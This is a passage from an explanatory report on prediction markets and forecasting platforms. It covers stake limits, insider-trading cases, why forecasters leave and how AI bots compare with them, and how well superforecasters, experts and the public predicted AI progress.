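The evidence from 2024 is mixed. PredictIt's worse score on the national presidential race came from a single outcome, which it gave an average chance of only 53% in the last month. On the same days, it scored 0.193 in Georgia and Wisconsin against Kalshi's 0.182, and 0.119 in the Arizona and Ohio Senate races against Kalshi's 0.117. These differences are too small to be much evidence about caps.

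PredictStreet (2026) describes a Vanderbilt study that found PredictIt 26 percentage points more accurate than Polymarket in 2024. Small stakes from many people might give a better signal than large stakes from a few, but a site that lists a few prominent races can also look more accurate than one that lists thousands of obscure questions. Crane and Strumpf compared matching contests and found no such advantage for PredictIt.

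Traders seem to behave differently under a cap. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36% on him. Crane and Strumpf see this as further evidence that the cap is to blame, but PredictIt's users may simply have been more partisan than Kalshi's.

Caps do limit how large a position one trader can build. To build the $30 million position that one trader reportedly held on Polymarket in 2024, someone on PredictIt would have needed more than 35,000 accounts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that large trades in Kalshi's political markets were associated with prices that were too close to 50%. The paper discusses whether position limits would help, but concludes that the evidence does not justify recommending them, because large trades may also contain information.

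*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the older evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from sites with strict caps on stakes. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic project, let each trader invest at most $500. Those results may not carry over to markets where one person can stake millions, which could be more or less accurate.

### Kalshi's limits and Betfair's charge

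Kalshi also once barred anyone from holding more than $25,000 in any contract, according to its *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023), which proposed changing that rule. It now sets limits for each kind of contract. In one filing, it raised the limit on a contract about the S&P 500 stock index from $25,000 to $7 million.

The right size for a stake limit depends on how much research a question needs. If a 60-cent contract is really worth 70 cents, as in the last section's example, a $25,000 stake has an expected profit of about $4,200, which pays for perhaps a few days' work. A $7 million stake has an expected profit of over $1.1 million, enough to pay a team of analysts, but only if other traders will take the other side at 60 cents. In a small market, the price will reach 70 cents long before anyone has staked $25,000, so the limit makes no difference.

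Dawson (2026), in *Kalshi introduces new monthly deposit limit for young adult traders*, reports that Kalshi also caps how much 18- to 20-year-olds can deposit each month. A deposit limit restricts accurate forecasters less than a stake limit does, because they can still bet their winnings. It mostly restrains people who keep losing and adding more money, whom a market has the least reason to give influence.

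Instead of capping its most profitable customers, Betfair introduced an extra charge on them in 2008 and raised the top rate to 60% of their profits in 2011. Unlike PredictIt's fees, a charge on net profit doesn't turn a good bet into a bad one. At the 60% rate, the trader in the 93-cent example would keep about $15 of the expected $37 profit and would still want to buy.

The charge reduces the reward for research, however. If it costs £100 to discover something that would earn £200, a customer who keeps 40% of the profit has no reason to look for it. Betfair's prices may therefore still reflect what its customers know, while its best customers learn less. Its good Brier score in 2024 is weak evidence against this, because a presidential election attracts enough money to pay for research even after a large charge.

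### Trading on inside knowledge

On many questions, somebody knows the answer before the public does. An employee may know when a product will come out, or a soldier when an operation will start. Until recently, it was unclear how far American insider-trading rules applied to bets made with such knowledge. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) describes an advisory of 25 February 2026 in which the CFTC's enforcement staff said that the agency's bans on certain trading practices cover event contracts, and that both the exchanges and the CFTC enforce those bans.

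In March, Beast Industries, the YouTube star MrBeast's company, fired a video editor whom Kalshi had accused of insider trading. The editor had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, according to Pollard (2026) in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*. In April, the CFTC brought a case against a US service member over contracts related to the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the law firm Katten.

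In May, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using the company's internal search data to win about $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets were on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day (Sidley, *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, 2026). Prosecutors say the engineer traded as "AlphaRaccoon" (Fortune, 2026). The charges include commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, calls this the second known federal criminal case over prediction-market trades.

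In the case most relevant to forecasts about AI, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket and other prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. WIRED also reported 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets. Suspicious timing does not prove insider trading, since some well-timed bets are luck.

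OpenAI's policy, as its spokesperson described it, bars employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, but does not bar them from trading altogether. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple gave its employees and contractors a similar warning in November. Banks have gone further. Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*, found that at least half of the largest American banks limit their employees' personal trades on prediction markets.

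### The arguments about banning insiders

The economist Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market maker described in the last section, opposes these bans because prediction markets exist to produce accurate prices and insiders have the most accurate information. BlockEden.xyz's *The Paradox at the Heart of Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that he compares them to a newspaper refusing to hear from its best sources. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi used to court people with inside information on the grounds that their bets were a useful signal.

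Prosecutors stress fairness, saying that the engineer at Google knew the results while the people on the other side of the bets did not. Losses to insiders also affect the forecast, so they may matter even to someone who cares more about forecasts than about traders' losses.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and one trader in ten knows the outcome. The others are as likely to buy as to sell, and a market maker can't tell which traders know. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders will be to buy, and if it isn't, 45% will be. A buy order therefore raises the probability to 55%, so a market maker who sells a Yes share for less than 55 cents will lose money on average. By the same reasoning, one who pays more than 45 cents will too. If three traders in ten know the outcome, the two prices move to 65 and 35 cents.

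A careful researcher without inside information who puts the chance at 53% will no longer trade in this market, because neither price offers a profit. Having one insider in every ten traders keeps out about as much of this knowledge as PredictIt's fees did at the same price.

But the insiders also move the price towards the truth, because each order shifts the market maker's estimate and insiders always trade in the right direction. If the event is going to happen, the price will typically reach about 69% after 40 trades and 98% after 200. A busy market with some insiders can therefore become much more accurate than one without them, while a market with only a few trades gets most of the harm and little of the benefit. If insiders wait until the day before an announcement, the price will be very accurate for only one day, whereas the research they have kept out might have been useful for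 months.

Insiders can also change the outcome they are betting on. An employee who can delay a product could bet against its on-time release and then delay it. The forecast would then be accurate because the trader caused the outcome, and the temptation to do this grows with the size of the market. Trading can also expose secrets, such as the date of a military operation, which harms the employer or government keeping them.

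A ban removes these problems only if people obey it. Polymarket users don't have to show their real names publicly, so market makers still have to protect themselves against insiders who break the rules. Prices also still lack the information held by insiders who follow the rules. Enforcement has made rule-breakers more likely to be caught, and the 2026 cases may deter people who could lose their careers.

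The effect of trading bans on AI forecasts probably depends on the question. Some people at a developer know nearly everything about when a model will be released, so a ban that works will make the price on that question noticeably less accurate. Nobody knows whether AI will reach some ability by 2035, but laboratory staff have years of expertise and an early view of unreleased systems. A rule like OpenAI's still lets them bet on their general expertise, at least in principle, although it is hard for a researcher to set aside what they saw at work. A rule against all trading would keep both their expertise and their early view out of the price.

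### Which limits apply to published forecasts

The venues with the strictest restrictions on winners are the ones whose prices people quote least often as forecasts.

| Venue | Limits on people who win | Other limits on accurate participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | Reduced stakes, closed accounts | Maximum bets |
| Betfair | Extra charge on the largest winners | Commission on winnings |
| PredictIt | None by record | $3,500 per contract |
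| Kalshi | None by record | Limits for each contract, some in the millions; insider-trading rules |
| Polymarket | None by record | Insider-trading rules |
| Metaculus | None | No money at stake |

Chepkova (2026), in *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, says professional traders are attracted to Polymarket partly because it doesn't limit winners. Anyone who can beat its prices can keep doing so until the profit disappears, whereas a bookmaker could limit someone with the same record to $10 bets.

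Forecasts about AI mostly come from Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi, so stake factors hardly affect them. Position limits probably don't matter much either, because AI markets tend to be small. Trading in Polymarket's Mathematical Olympiad contract, for example, totaled $1 million, or roughly $1,100 per trader. An expert who wanted to put $100,000 into a market of that size would run out of people to bet against before reaching any position limit.

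## Why accurate forecasters stop, and who replaces them

The sites that publish most forecasts about AI rarely turn accurate forecasters away, but they can still lose them when people get busy, take paid work, or stop going back to old questions. No platform seems to publish how many of its accurate forecasters leave compared with everyone else, so the evidence is partial and comes from research tournaments and contest figures.

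### How many people stay

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the Good Judgment Project lost 7% of its participants during the first season and 3% during the second. More people left between the seasons. Of the 1,648 people who started the second season, 86% (about 1,420) were returning, which is 63% of the 2,246 who had started the first. If the 86% covers only the people in prediction polls, the share who returned is 51%.

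Superforecasters were more likely to return. The project picked 60 of them after the first season, and Atanasov and colleagues report enough detail to track them and their successors.

| Group | Started the season | Came back for the next |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, first season | 2,246 | 51–63% |
| Superforecasters, second season | 60 | 49 (82%) |
| Superforecasters, third season | 126 | 107 (85%) |

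This is the closest thing to published data on how retention varies with accuracy, and it suggests that the best forecasters were the most likely to stay. But they also had a title, an elite team and free trips to workshops, so the same may not hold on a site that offers none of these. Five superforecasters who sat out the third season returned for the fourth, so some departures were temporary. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The rest probably include people whose accuracy slipped as well as people who left.

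Even a 15% loss of superforecasters is hard to replace. The project promoted the top 2% of each group, so replacing 19 superforecasters meant running about 950 ordinary forecasters through a whole season. Ordinary forecasters are easier to replace. In the fourth season 62% of them were new, and Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that people with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as people with one.

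IARPA's later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, shows how much retention depends on pay. Its 2018 season used volunteers. One research group received 1,939 of them, all of whom had completed tests lasting about 50 minutes. Only 559 made a forecast, and 326 made five or more.

In 2019 the competition paid people $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts. The same group's 547 paid forecasters made an average of 134 forecasts each, enough for 27 sessions in a season of about 34 weeks (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2024). The recruiters had chosen people with experience of long studies and removed some whose written reasons were poor, so pay was not the only difference. A forecaster who completed every weekly session earned about $680, while the accuracy prizes, awarded twice, were worth at most $200 each. Benjamin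 and colleagues say this system put retention ahead of accuracy, and that a different balance would probably have changed the forecasts' quality. They have published their forecasters' activity and scores, so someone could calculate how retention varied with accuracy that season.

The best available figures for public platforms measure how active people are after joining. *AI forecasting in 2026* counts the entrants in three Metaculus Cups who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

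| Metaculus Cup | Entrants | Forecast on more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 (9%) |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 (8%) |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 (5%) |

The number of entrants doubled, but the number of regulars hardly changed. Some of the other entrants may have sensibly chosen only a few questions they knew about. Still, total sign-ups are a poor guide to how many people keep a site's forecasts current. The same caution applies to the 17,000 registrations Metaculus reports for its 2025 contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates.

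### Why people leave

Good forecasting takes time. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters spent several hours a week on it, and some more than ten, according to Moore and colleagues. The project paid $250 for each season after the first, plus $100 for returning, which is about $3 an hour for someone who spent three hours a week over nine months. In Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge*, a winner who had answered every question on Good Judgment Open in 2024 says that keeping this up was becoming too difficult and that they plan to concentrate on a few challenges. Such cutbacks may not hurt the site's forecasts, because people who answered many questions in the Good Judgment Project tended to be less accurate. Leaving old forecasts in place without updating them does more harm.

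People have less reason to return when questions take a long time to resolve. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for about three and a half months on average, so forecasters saw plenty of results within a season. The project's high retention may therefore be weak evidence about retention on a site whose questions run until 2031.

Accurate forecasters also get better offers elsewhere. Metaculus reports that its first Bridgewater contest led to several job offers for top performers. The prospect of a job probably helped attract the 17,000 people who signed up for the next contest, so a contest that draws new forecasters can also lose some of the best ones to employers. A forecaster who joins a private firm may not have time to answer public questions, or may not be allowed to. One who moves to Polymarket no longer contributes to Metaculus, but their knowledge still reaches the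 public through the market price. Nobody seems to have counted how many forecasters make either move.

Forecasters sometimes stop because their platform closes. IARPA dropped four of its five research groups after two seasons, and the Good Judgment Project took in some of their forecasters. Research tournaments end when their funding does, and a forecaster who moves elsewhere usually has to build a new track record.

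A rule change can have a milder version of the same effect. Metaculus still calculates the points that its users once collected but no longer uses them. Its medal rankings now favour people who keep forecasting, because a medal's value halves every year. A gold medal starts at 10 points and a silver at 4, so after two years a gold is worth 2.5 points, less than a new silver.

### What two departures do to a forecast

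Suppose ten people answer a question. Two with excellent records say 70%, and the other eight say 40%. Then the two leave.

| How the platform combines forecasts | All ten | After the two leave |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40% | 40% |
| Plain mean | 46% | 40% |
| Mean that counts the two triple | 53% | 40% |
| Mean that counts the two 16 times | 64% | 40% |

The Good Judgment Project's top weight for ordinary forecasters is roughly sixteen. The more a platform relies on its best forecasters, the more its forecast changes when they leave. The median doesn't change, because their forecasts never affected it.

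Weighting is still worthwhile here. If the true chance is 70%, the weighted forecasts are better than the others while the two forecasters are present and no worse after they leave. But readers may see a forecast drop from 53% to 40% and assume that something has happened in the world. A platform could prevent this by showing how many forecasters with good records are still active on each question.

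Who leaves matters far more than how many leave. Benjamin and colleagues tested this on the 2019 forecasts, using a Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. Discarding 38% of the forecasts at random worsened the overall score only from 0.397 to 0.402. Repeatedly dropping the least accurate forecasters removed about as many forecasts but improved the score to 0.376. Losing the most accurate people should make forecasts worse, as it did in the Metaculus employee's test with reputation scores.

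### Forecasts that nobody updates

An accurate forecaster who loses interest often leaves a forecast behind, and it can become wrong without any major news. For example, an event might have a 50% chance of happening within five years, with the same chance each month if it hasn't happened already. If it hasn't happened after two and a half years, the chance that it will happen in the remaining time is 29%. Someone who forecast 50% on the first day and never updated is now 21 points too high, although 50% was correct at the time.

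Weighting people by track record makes this worse. In the example with ten people, suppose news arrives that should lower everyone's forecast to 20%. The two accurate forecasters have stopped looking, so their forecasts stay at 70% while the other eight update. The plain mean is then 30%, but the mean that counts those two triple is 41%. A platform that weights people by track record therefore also needs a way to deal with old forecasts.

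| Aggregate | Forecasts it uses |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, ordinary teams | Newest 20% |
| Good Judgment Project, superforecaster teams | Newest 73% |
| Benjamin and colleagues' 2019 system | Newest 40%, with older ones counting for less |
| Metaculus Community Prediction | All that are still standing, with newer ones counting for more |

The Good Judgment Project chose what percentage of forecasts to keep by testing what had worked in earlier seasons. It could keep far more of the superforecasters' forecasts, probably because they updated more often, so fewer were stale. Their teams were also smaller, so discarding a forecast did more harm.

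Metaculus also automatically withdraws forecasts once they are older than 10% of a question's lifetime. Forecasters get a reminder email first and can change the percentage in their settings. They keep the score they had already earned, good or bad.

On the five-year question, the rule's 10% limit is six months, during which the correct forecast falls only from 50% to 46%. Without major news, the rule therefore limits the error from not updating a forecast to about 4 percentage points. On a ten-year question the limit is a year, so old forecasts last longest on the questions that people are least likely to revisit.

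Withdrawing older forecasts affects the Community Prediction more when the crowd is small. With 100 forecasters, Metaculus' recency weights already give the older half of forecasts only about 4% of the total weight, so withdrawing them changes little. With ten forecasters, the older half has 25%. Small crowds are also harmed most by losing forecasters, and the rule withdraws neglected forecasts along with those that their owners still believe but haven't reaffirmed.

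### Bots as replacements

Programs don't stop out of boredom, and rechecking an old question takes them very little work. On its page for a later tournament, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)*, IARPA describes machine forecasts as easier to scale than human ones but often badly suited to unusual or newly emerging issues. The 2019 results fit that description. Benjamin and colleagues used statistical models that projected past data, such as prices and interest rates, into the future. Their combined system beat a human-only rival, with a Brier score of 0.307 against 0.340, but adding the models' forecasts to the final aggregate accounted for only about 3% of that lead.

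The models were more useful as a backup for missing forecasters. When the researchers removed forecasters at random, the aggregate lost less accuracy if it included the models. Their best formula gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with suitable data, so its share of the total weight would rise from 7% with 100 average forecasters to 44% with ten.

Today's bots use language models and can attempt almost any question. The Metaculus Cup is a good place to compare them with the public. One bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another run of the same bot came 23rd of 539 that fall. A third entry came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These ranks overstate how well the bots did, because most human entrants answered only some of the questions. Among people who forecast on more than 75% of the questions, the bots finished in the lower half each time.

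Then, in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). No AI had won the Cup before. Luck can decide a single contest, but comparisons with professionals also show AI systems catching up. In spring 2025, Metaculus' Pro Forecasters led the best bots by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the lead was the 0.26 points that Wilson reported, a statistical tie, and it had been similarly small that spring. On the peer score's scale, a 20-point lead is like giving the right answer a 73% probability when a rival gives it 60%, while a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 60.2%.

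An earlier comparison was less favourable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) shows AI models still well behind the Pros as of May. Part of the difference may come from what Metaculus was testing. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard that gives every model the same fixed prompt, while contest entrants can build research tools around a model and combine several of its answers.

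The contests between bots and Pros leave out updating. Metaculus says that its main bot tournaments do not require entrants to update their forecasts. Human forecasters fall short most often at updating, which should be easier for a program that runs every morning. The bots' win in the Cup is some evidence that they can do it.

Bots can also forecast on more questions than people. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten Pros forecast on 99 of them.

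### What happens to the people

By spring 2026 there was little sign that bots were driving people away from Metaculus. Its Cup attracted twice as many entrants as before, even though bots had been placing in the top 7%. But no bot had yet won, and people who compete for rank may be less willing to enter a contest they expect to lose to software.

Competition from bots for prize money gives accurate forecasters another reason to leave. Bots can't win the Cup's prizes, but they can win prizes in Metaculus' Market Pulse contests. In the example from the section on prizes, three entrants with scores of 300, 200 and 100 earned 64%, 29% and 7% of the pool. If a bot joined and also scored 300, the leader's share would fall to 39% and the third entrant's to 4%. The actual loss would be larger, because the bot's good forecasts would also lower everyone else's peer scores. Advertisements like Mercor's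 also offer accurate forecasters hundreds of dollars an hour to help train AI forecasters.

If people do leave, bots don't replace them in the Community Prediction, because Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default, though users can view a version that includes them. The case for changing the default is that the best bots are now more accurate than most of the people whose forecasts count. The main argument against it is that many bots may make the same mistakes, since they rely on a few companies' models and read the same news.

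In a hypothetical case, ten people each typically miss the best available estimate by 20 points, and ten bots each typically miss it by 10. The bots' errors have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually miss in the same direction. The people's errors are independent of one another in one version of the case and have a correlation of 0.3 in another. In both versions, they are unrelated to the bots' errors.

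| Whose forecasts the platform averages | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Ten bots | 9.1 points |
| Ten people with independent errors | 6.3 points |
| Ten people who share some errors | 12.2 points |
| Ten bots and ten independent people | 5.5 points |
| Ten bots and ten people who share some errors | 7.6 points |

Each bot is twice as accurate as each person, but ten people whose errors are independent still beat the bots. The people lose that advantage if they share some errors, as most real crowds do. In both cases a crowd of people and bots does best, so a platform gains from keeping its human forecasters even after bots have become more accurate.

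That gain depends on people and machines making different mistakes. They did in 2019, according to Benjamin and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.3 between the accuracy of their best statistical model and that of their best human aggregate on each question. Language models learn from what people write, so their mistakes are probably closer to people's than the statistical model's were.

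The results on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, raise a similar doubt. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argued that the best models had caught up. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest to doing so. Copying the price would have matched or beaten nearly every entrant, but it would add nothing to an aggregate that already uses the price.

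Excluding bots doesn't keep a human crowd independent either, because people can ask a chatbot and enter its answer as their own. If the eight people who said 40% in the earlier example had all consulted the same model, the platform would have three opinions but still count ten forecasters. Some use of models can help, however. In the 2019 experiment, people who could see a model's forecasts produced an aggregate with a Brier score 6% better than people who couldn't, though the difference could have been due to chance. Individually, only the more skilled forecasters benefited.

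Publishing human and AI forecasts separately avoids having to choose how much weight to give the AI. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, does this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting systems. Readers can see where people and AI systems disagree, but they have to check the dates, because the forecasts come from different days and a gap may only mean that one is older.

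## Forecasts of AI progress that have been checked

The tests of weighting, selection and extremizing in the earlier sections mostly used questions about politics and economics. These methods are harder to test on AI questions, because few had resolved until recently and the field changes quickly. Metaculus has a long record of AI forecasts, and since 2022 researchers have also compared superforecasters with people who work on AI.

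### Metaculus' record up to 2023

Metaculus' first results on AI looked good. In 2019 it ran a tournament with the AI Index, which gathers statistics about the field. The organisers drew up 100 questions through interviews and collected about 2,700 forecasts. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the community's average Brier score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146.

By March 2023 the record looked much worse. Metaculus' track record page gave the Community Prediction a score of 0.237 on the category "Artificial intelligence" and 0.126 on all questions. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25, so one analyst concluded that the community's AI forecasts were close to random. The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by track record and then pushed the result toward 0% or 100%, scored 0.168 on the same category.

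A second count, in April 2023, combined all of Metaculus' AI categories. The table gives Brier scores for yes/no questions.

| Questions | Number resolved | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, averaged over the time each was open | 64 | 0.210 | **0.160** |
| AI, a tenth of the way through | 64 | 0.226 | **0.182** |
| All subjects, averaged over the time each was open | 1,735 | 0.127 | **0.122** |
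| All subjects, a tenth of the way through | about 1,670 | 0.160 | **0.152** |

The Metaculus Prediction's lead was ten times as large on AI questions as on questions in general. Always giving the right answer 54% would score 0.210, and always giving it 60% would score 0.160. The lead was already there early in each question's life, so it did not come only from reacting faster to late news.

But the sample has only 64 questions, and the result depends on which ones are included. A third of the Metaculus Prediction's lead comes from one series of seven questions, on which it scored 0.051 and the community 0.203. Metaculus objected that the figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Its own calculation also used 64 yes/no questions, but gave scores of 0.207 for the community and 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction, which halves the lead.

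A raw score of 0.207 is also weak evidence that the community forecast badly. Metaculus' staff simulated the outcomes of those 64 questions as if the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Many of the questions were close to even odds, where nobody can expect to score well. The staff suspected that AI questions are harder than most.

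On 88 AI questions about quantities and dates, however, the Community Prediction scored better than the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus scored these questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns a forecast into many yes/no questions (will the number be below 10, below 11 and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, where lower is better and a forecast that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.172. A staff member explained that the community had been overconfident on the questions it did worst on, and that extremizing made this worse.

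The aggregate that used track records was better on one kind of AI question and slightly worse on the other. Neither comparison separates the effect of the weights from that of extremizing.

### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

A 2022 tournament gives a cleaner comparison of people with good general records and people who know the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they made forecasts, explained them to one another and revised them. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

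By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, three of which were about scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
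| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On the peer score's scale, the experts led by 132 points on the Olympiad question. The same improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent tests.

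The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. On all six questions the superforecasters predicted less technological change than the experts did.

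Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. An educated sample of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, about the distance from the middle of a group to its bottom 3%. A platform would therefore have gained much more accuracy by choosing either group over the public than by choosing one group over the other.

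The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. But the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended each existing trend, and a typical participant didn't beat a rule that predicted no change. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and these rules do well on those.

Giving more weight to superforecasters, who have good records on geopolitical questions, would have made the AI forecasts worse. A plain average of the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts gives the four AI outcomes a probability of about 17%. Counting the superforecasters three times as much as the experts would have lowered that to 13%.

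### One year ahead

Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. The survey did not select them for accuracy, but 73% said they had some experience of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

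| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
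| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On FrontierMath, a Metaculus forecast from only 22 people was nearly as accurate, at 42.4% (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*).

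The large error was in the revenue forecast, which was far too low. This was partly because the starting figure was out of date, as the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the outcome.

Accuracy also depended on when people answered. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The median forecast from before the announcement was well below the final result, and the median from after it was slightly above. A platform that weighted people by track record but kept forecasts from before the announcement could have lost more accuracy from the outdated forecasts than it gained from the weighting.

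The survey results show some signs that forecasting skill carries over to AI. Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th, and Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. Even Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence. But these are only two of 421 respondents, and luck plays a large part in a ranking based on the ten questions that could be scored.

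Respondents' general views about AI did not predict their accuracy. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. This half forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two halves were about equally accurate on the benchmark questions, so a platform could not have improved its forecast by choosing one half over the other.

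The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced a new edition of the survey, which cannot be fully scored yet because it covers the current year.

### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The second survey, held from August to September 2025, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

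Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% in September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

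In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed. It solved five of the 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven points. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which is too far above 14% for the size of the test to explain.

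By spring 2026 the panel had raised its forecasts, but AI still progressed faster than predicted. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. This figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

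Mathematics produced the largest surprise. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers put an achievement of this kind at about 2054. As a panel member, Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

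Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, also did well, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and several of them concern the same underlying progress, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that most people underestimated it. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

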